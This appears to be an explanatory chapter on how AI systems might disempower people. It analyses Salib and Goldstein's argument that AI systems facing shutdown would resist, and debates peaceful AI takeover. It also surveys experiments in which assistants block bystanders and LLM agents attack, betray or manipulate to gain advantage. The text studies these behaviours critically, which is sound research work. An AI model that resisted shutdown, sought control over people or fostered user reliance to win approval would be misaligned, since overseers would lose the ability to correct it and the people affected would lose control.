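Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. They focus on artificial general intelligence, which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such a system would now legally be the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 percent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system would then have a strong reason to resist, which would give people more reason to act against it.

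In their model, this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the smear campaign in the election example. Both sides attack, though both would prefer peace. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the humans' listed first.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein consider several legal remedies. Threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't help much, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose. A right not to be switched off would help AI systems only at people's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to honour it as the systems grew more capable. A peace contract wouldn't work, because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach.

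They propose instead that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and an attack would destroy the value of all future bargains.

Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both stay peaceful, raising it from 3 to 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so peace becomes a Nash equilibrium. Trade also avoids the gunslingers' problem, because the attacker loses the trade even if nobody survives to punish the attack.

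But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so war is an equilibrium too. With these payoffs, each side prefers peace only if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to attack. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking. People and AI systems might find that harder if they understood each other less well than states do.

Trade can also help with a commitment problem. In the five-period example, suppose A and B together get 1.2 rather than 1 in each period they remain at peace, while the winner of a war still gets 1 per period. Waiting could then be worth up to 3.4 to A, slightly more than the 3.3 it expects from fighting. But the gains have to last. If they stopped after the second period, waiting would be worth at most 2.8, and A would attack at once.

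A serious objection is that AI systems may eventually have no reason to buy human labour. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could keep a comparative advantage even if AI systems became better at every task. Suppose a system can do £1,000 worth of research in an hour and would need an hour to clean the laboratory. It would gain by paying a person anything less than £1,000 to do the cleaning, even if the person took five hours.

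This argument for trade works only while the system's own time is scarce. If the system could run another copy of itself for £3 an hour, and the copy cleaned equally well, it would pay a person no more than £3 for cleaning that takes the copy an hour. Even when comparative advantage makes trade worthwhile, the system might gain more from force. When a person's work is worth £10 a day to the system, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth £15 a day, the system gains by taking those resources if the attempt costs it less than £5 a day.

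Another worry is that giving AI systems these rights would shift the balance of power. Systems that could own property might become very rich, and no contract signed today could guarantee how they would use that wealth once the courts depended on them. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways. They see private law rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties directly on AI systems. If the systems owned property, courts could at least take it from them when they broke the law.

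Trade might also disempower people peacefully. In the discussion under Carlsmith's 2024 post, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI system could sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips without the expense and danger of a war. He added that almost nobody shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. Erich Grunewald replied that our ancestors had similar reasons to trade with the Neanderthals, who still died out largely because of human activity. Barnett agreed that less capable populations sometimes disappear this way, but denied that this is what normally happens when they live beside more capable ones with different values.

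Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that Barnett's argument does little to reassure someone who worries about any AI takeover, peaceful or violent. AI systems that had gained control lawfully might decide that people used too many resources, reduce people's rights and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett thought peaceful takeovers would be much better than violent ones and not very bad in themselves. Rights that make violence a poor choice could therefore prevent it and still leave people with little say over the future.

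### The cost of the attempt and the balance tomorrow

People who count what an agent could win but forget the cost of trying may expect it to take control when a deal would pay better. Suppose a brewery wants a farmer's spring, whose water is worth £10,000 a year for the next ten years, or £100,000 in total. The brewery has a 60 percent chance of winning the spring in court, and a case would cost each side £30,000. Suing therefore has an expected value of £30,000 to the brewery, while an informal agreement to share the water equally would be worth £50,000.

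Whether the brewery will sue now also depends on what will happen next year. Suppose a new law will then cut its chance of winning in court to 20 percent. Suing would no longer be worthwhile, so the farmer could stop sharing the water. That makes the informal agreement worth only about £5,000 to the brewery, so it should sue now. If the farmer can instead sign a ten-year lease that a court will enforce even after the law changes, the brewery can count on its £50,000 and has no reason to sue.

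## What experiments with artificial agents show

The brewery compares what it could win in court with what it could get by sharing. A program that has learned by trial and error may not make this kind of comparison, so researchers have to run it and measure what happens to other agents to find out whether it takes power from them.

### Measuring a loss of control

One measure is empowerment, or how much an agent's actions determine which states occur later. Suppose a bystander on a grid steps in one of four directions, each equally often, and always lands on a different square. Knowing which way it stepped narrows four equally likely squares to one, so its empowerment is 2 bits of information. If boxes block two of the directions, and a blocked step leaves it where it was, its empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes surround it, its empowerment is 0.

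In general, empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the later state:

empowerment = the sum, over all actions a and states s, of P(a) × P(s | a) × log₂ [P(s | a) / P(s)]

Here P(s | a) is the probability of ending up in state s after action a, and P(s) is its probability when the action is unknown. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced the measure in 2005, used the highest value an agent could get by varying how often it takes each action. Some later experiments instead use the value for how the agent actually behaves.

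Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence which states it reaches, not how many states it reaches. If an assistant carried the bystander to every square regardless of which way the bystander tried to walk, the bystander would see the whole grid but have an empowerment of 0. The measure also ignores how valuable the states are. A prisoner who can choose which of four corners to stand in has 2 bits of empowerment, more than the 1 bit of a patient who can choose whether to have an operation.

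The disempowerment an assistant causes is the bystander's total empowerment over an episode with a reference assistant, minus the total with the tested assistant. If the bystander has 2 bits at each of five steps with the reference assistant, and 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 0 bits with the tested one, the totals are 10 and 7 bits, and the loss is 3 bits.

### An assistant in the bystander's way

Claire Yang and colleagues ran this comparison in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They put three programs on a 5 by 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. Two of the programs, a user and a bystander, stand in for people. Each walks to a goal square, scores a point and gets a new goal elsewhere. The third program, an assistant, learns to help the user and gets no reward for helping or hurting the bystander.

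The assistant comes in four versions. The weakest has a body and can push boxes next to it, and the second can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box on the grid. The strongest can also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues trained each version separately for two objectives, raising the user's empowerment and working out the user's goal to help reach it.

The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each version, 400 in all. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

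| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the objectives could easily be chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large to be chance in the last two. The objective therefore mattered more when the assistant could do more.

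Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse for the bystander. When the assistant was raising the user's empowerment, letting it move any box instead of only nearby ones cut the rate from 56 to 31 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to pick one that happens to hurt the bystander.

When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the rate was 96 percent if the assistant pursued the user's goal and 27 percent if it raised the user's empowerment. The proposed explanation is that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them. An assistant raising the user's empowerment calculates that empowerment by assuming the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and gains less by stopping them.

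In the layouts with the heaviest losses, the assistants hurt the bystander in different ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it in place because the user never needed to go to that corner.

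Taking power from another party is an aim, rather than a side effect, if the power-seeker would be worse off were the other party to regain it. The assistant in the corner case would lose nothing if the bystander got out without its help, so leaving the bystander there is a side effect. If the explanation is right, the freezing assistant would do worse with the bystander free, so freezing is an aim, although neither assistant's objective mentions the bystander.

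### Trade-off actions

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also gives a condition under which an assistant is bound to disempower the bystander:

1. An action is a trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it raises the user's empowerment over the rest of the episode and lowers the bystander's by at least some amount δ.
2. Let η be how many more trade-offs the trained assistant makes than the reference assistant would, with later ones counting slightly less.
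3. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently.
4. If η × δ is greater than ε, the bystander loses empowerment overall.

For example, if the assistant makes 5 extra trade-offs that each take at least 0.4 bits from the bystander, the bystander loses at least 2 bits to those trade-offs. If everything else gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander's net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

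The theorem is nearly true by definition, since the bystander loses if its losses exceed its gains. The size of the user's gain isn't in the inequality and matters only as a reason why an assistant would learn to make trade-offs. Still, under the theorem the harm comes from what the assistant does, so a layout full of narrow passages is harmless if the assistant never closes them.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, where each person had to pick up a key before reaching a goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly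 fewer.

The equal weights were arbitrary, and nobody has a correct set. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is hard in a busy office.

### What the percentages depend on

The random assistant is a questionable baseline. It sometimes moves boxes by luck, so it might free a bystander trapped in the corner. A trained assistant that leaves the box alone then counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant. The error can also go the other way. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which makes the trained assistant look better than it would if compared with an assistant that did nothing.

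The study counts any loss of empowerment, however small, as disempowerment. A rate near 50 percent is therefore roughly what we would see if training had raised or lowered the bystander's empowerment at random, but random changes can't explain a rate of 96 percent. The rates also depend on the layout. The same kind of user-only objective disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of the random layouts and in 96 percent of the layouts with keys. Even the random layouts weren't typical, because the program that generated them always started the user next to boxes that could trap it.

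Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment also ignores what the assistant would do next. They tried each of an agent's possible first moves, had every other agent act at random, and recorded where the agent was three steps later. The bystander's score therefore reflects the position the assistant has left it in, but the score is the same whether the assistant is about to block every exit or will never move from its square.

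The user and bystander also follow fixed rules, as the human did in Harris's simulations once it had finished learning. A real bystander would complain, learn another route or switch the assistant off. The simulated office is also small, with only 25 squares. The study therefore shows that helping one person can disempower another without anybody wanting it to, but its percentages are very weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

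### Fighting over apples

Studying deliberate disempowerment requires a setting where an agent gains from a rival's loss. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built one, a game called Gathering, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two programs collect apples on a grid for a reward of 1 each, and every apple grows back after a delay. Each program can also fire a beam that removes its rival from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting the rival earns no reward in itself, so a program's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

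The programs learned from experience over 40 million steps. They used the beam more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. We would expect this pattern if disempowering the rival were a means to an end, because the behaviour faded when there was less to gain from it.

Programs that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, since shooting a rival brings a reward only later. Programs with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues attributed to aiming at a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves get a larger reward if they catch their prey together. Cooperation was the harder skill to learn in that game, and the larger networks cooperated more.

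Gathering is still in use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses it to test strategies that language models write.

### Two starving agents

Language models raise a different problem, because they were trained on a lot of text about people fighting over food. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight of them in a simulated world where every step uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. An agent can share energy with a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food.

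The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared. In a second version, marked "Game", Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
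| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of the paper describes the opposite pattern to its table.)

Five of the eight models never attacked. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which would fit six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. Even if the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 8 percent of the time.

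Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have something like a survival instinct, absorbed from human writing. They point out that the prompt contained no instruction to survive, and they take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" version as a sign that its attacks were more than strategic play. But the prompt did include statements that agents die without energy and that they can "attack and kill other agents" to get some, and the form the model filled in each turn had a line for naming a victim. A model that was continuing a familiar kind of story would do much the same, and it might also behave differently once told that the story was a game.

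Another test in the same study makes it less likely that a single survival instinct explains the attacks. The experimenters ordered each model to fetch treasure from the far side of a strip of lethal poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, although it had attacked its neighbour in half of the starvation trials. Model size doesn't explain the attacks either, although the paper suggests it does, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the larger models and never attacked.

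### How much the prompt decides

Later experiments told the models what goals to pursue, which makes the effect of the prompt easier to see. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which five small models spent energy on every word they produced and earned it by answering exam questions. A 2,000-token answer (tokens are roughly pieces of words) would use 60 units of energy for one of the smaller models and 90 for the largest, while an easy question earned 200. A model that ran out of energy shut down until another model donated some.

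In half the runs, each model's objective was to maximise its own energy, and in the other half it was to maximise the group's total. With the group objective, models donated energy to revive others and sometimes shut themselves down as a result. In one variant, models could also sabotage a rival using little energy. They rarely did, though with the selfish objective some of the advice they gave each other was self-serving. Models could also hurt each other without sabotage, because those that solved the same problem had to split the reward.

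In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) found far more aggression in a game without resources. In each round, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. He ran 80 games in each of four versions, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
| --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
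| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |

The prompt stated that the best outcome for a model was to attack while the other side did nothing, and the worst was to do nothing while the other side attacked. The attacks therefore show how models act when given the payoffs of a security dilemma, and aren't evidence of a preference for disempowering others.

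Oddly, nearly all of the extra restraint in the version with messages came before any agent had read one. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on. Judging from the average timing that Chupilkin reports, all but one of the 52 attacks in the basic version, and all but one of the 34 in the version with messages, came in the first round. Perhaps the agents expected talking to help, or perhaps a prompt that mentions communication simply makes them less likely to attack.

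Other wording pushes models towards cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models shared network capacity or acted as firms choosing how much to produce. They tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds and a situation that wasn't zero-sum. Cooperation between firms in such a market can hurt customers, because the firms usually produce less and charge more.

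*Human Values Matter* (2026) includes logs in which an agent given power as a value betrayed its neighbours. In one, it proposed an alliance to a neighbour with little cash and then attacked that neighbour. In another, it invited one neighbour to help attack a second, then attacked the neighbour it had invited. These logs are selected examples, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how common it is.

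Prompts can't be the whole explanation, because models reacted differently to the same one. The situation also matters. In a run from *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents used a shared battery until it was empty and then all turned to a power grid they were forbidden to touch. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) let some agents in a group of four act first or take more from a common resource, and concluded that cooperation among equals doesn't carry over to groups with unequal power. But its agents couldn't talk, punish each other or form coalitions, as people often do to keep a powerful neighbour in check.

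### Giving an agent a reason to limit power

Designers can also include power in an agent's objective. Li and Dennis measure a partner's power over an agent by how much the partner could lower the agent's reward by acting as harmfully as possible for one step. They train the agent to maximise its reward minus λ times that power, where λ sets the weight on power.

In their main example, two players each choose X, Y or Z. If both choose X, each gets 3. But a player who chooses X gets nothing if the other chooses Z, so X gives the other player a power of 3. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does, so Y gives the other no power. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the agent prefers Y once λ is above one third.

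Li and Dennis prove that this penalty is equivalent to expecting an enemy to take over a partner's move with probability λ. If that happens one time in three, X is worth ⅔ × 3 = 2, the same as Y. They also prove that there is always a set of strategies in which every player strikes its own best balance between reward and power. In a simulated kitchen, both of their training methods gave partners less power over an agent than training for reward alone did.

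The penalty has to apply in every situation, not just at the start. Otherwise, once one team member had failed, the others would have no further reason to guard against its failure and would go back to depending on it.

This objective protects the agent that has it, but not bystanders. It could also give the agent a new reason to disempower its partner. With λ at one half, X is worth 1.5 and Y is worth 2. If the agent could stop its partner from ever choosing Z, X would give the partner no power and be worth 3, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 1 to do so. Li and Dennis's agents could protect themselves only by changing their own moves, but a real agent might lose less by disabling its partner.

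Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025 that an AI system should take human power itself as its goal. As Oberman describes it, the system would "soft-maximise" measures of human power. Soft maximising usually means choosing better options more often, without always choosing the best one.

Any such objective needs a rule for combining different people's power. Suppose a system can give Ana 4 bits of empowerment and Ben none, or give each of them 1.5. If it maximizes a plain sum, it would choose the first option, by 4 to 3, and leave Ben with no control. If it adds the square roots instead, it would choose the second option, by about 2.4 to 2. The joint objective in Yang and colleagues' grid used a plain sum.

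### Limiting an adviser

Protecting people from an adviser takes different safeguards, because an adviser can't block a corridor. In Oberman's purely theoretical model, the adviser chooses each round between the most helpful answer and a slightly worse one that deepens the person's reliance. He uses a sixteen-round example to calculate when the adviser gains more from the worse answer.

The reliance-building answer loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval now. At first it raises the share of advice that the person follows by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Each round of delay reduces the value of approval by 5 percent. In a fifteen-round session, the fourteen later rounds add about 0.097 units, slightly less than the adviser lost. A sixteenth round brings the total to about 0.102, so the adviser gains more approval than it loses by building reliance.

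If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds. By then the person follows about 47 percent of the advice, and after that the adviser just gives its best answers. A more patient adviser, which values a reward only 1 percent less for each round of delay, keeps building reliance until the person follows about 90 percent of the advice.

Testing the adviser one message at a time before release would not stop reliance from growing. The test would certify that no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows, but every message meets that condition automatically. Oberman finds that two other safeguards are each effective against part of the problem. A limit on reliance that the conversation can't change restricts how much control the person can lose from then on. Wiping the adviser's memory and the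 person's reliance every fifteen rounds removes the reason to build reliance, though a person who already trusts the adviser could still follow too much of its advice.

Neither safeguard undoes the results of advice the person has already taken or restores skills they have stopped practising. Both also have drawbacks, because a limit restricts good advice along with bad, and people find it useful when an adviser remembers them.

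### Reading intent into a side effect

People can lose power without anyone intending it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that programs collecting text to train language models sent some small code-hosting sites so many requests that the sites went offline. The owners temporarily lost control of their sites, much as they would have in a deliberate attack. But the outages didn't serve the programs' purpose, which was to download pages from those sites.

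A language model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of its intent. Before attacking its neighbour, one of Masumori and Ikegami's agents apologised and explained that it needed energy to survive. A person who wrote that would be reporting a motive, but the model may have written it because characters in such stories say such things. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or pattern matching.

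A better check is to remove what the agent would gain from the other's loss and see whether it still harms the other. In Gathering, the shooting died down when there were plenty of apples, which suggests the agents had been shooting to get more of them. Suppose an assistant freezes a bystander in 60 of 100 episodes when the bystander and the user share a corridor. We could put a wall between them, so that the bystander can't get in the user's way. If the assistant now freezes the bystander in only 5 of 100 episodes, it was probably doing so to clear the corridor. If it still does so in 58, that explanation is wrong, and perhaps the assistant never learned to stop pressing a button that carried no penalty. The bystander in the shared corridor is frozen just as often in both cases, but rewarding the assistant less for a clear corridor would help only in the first.
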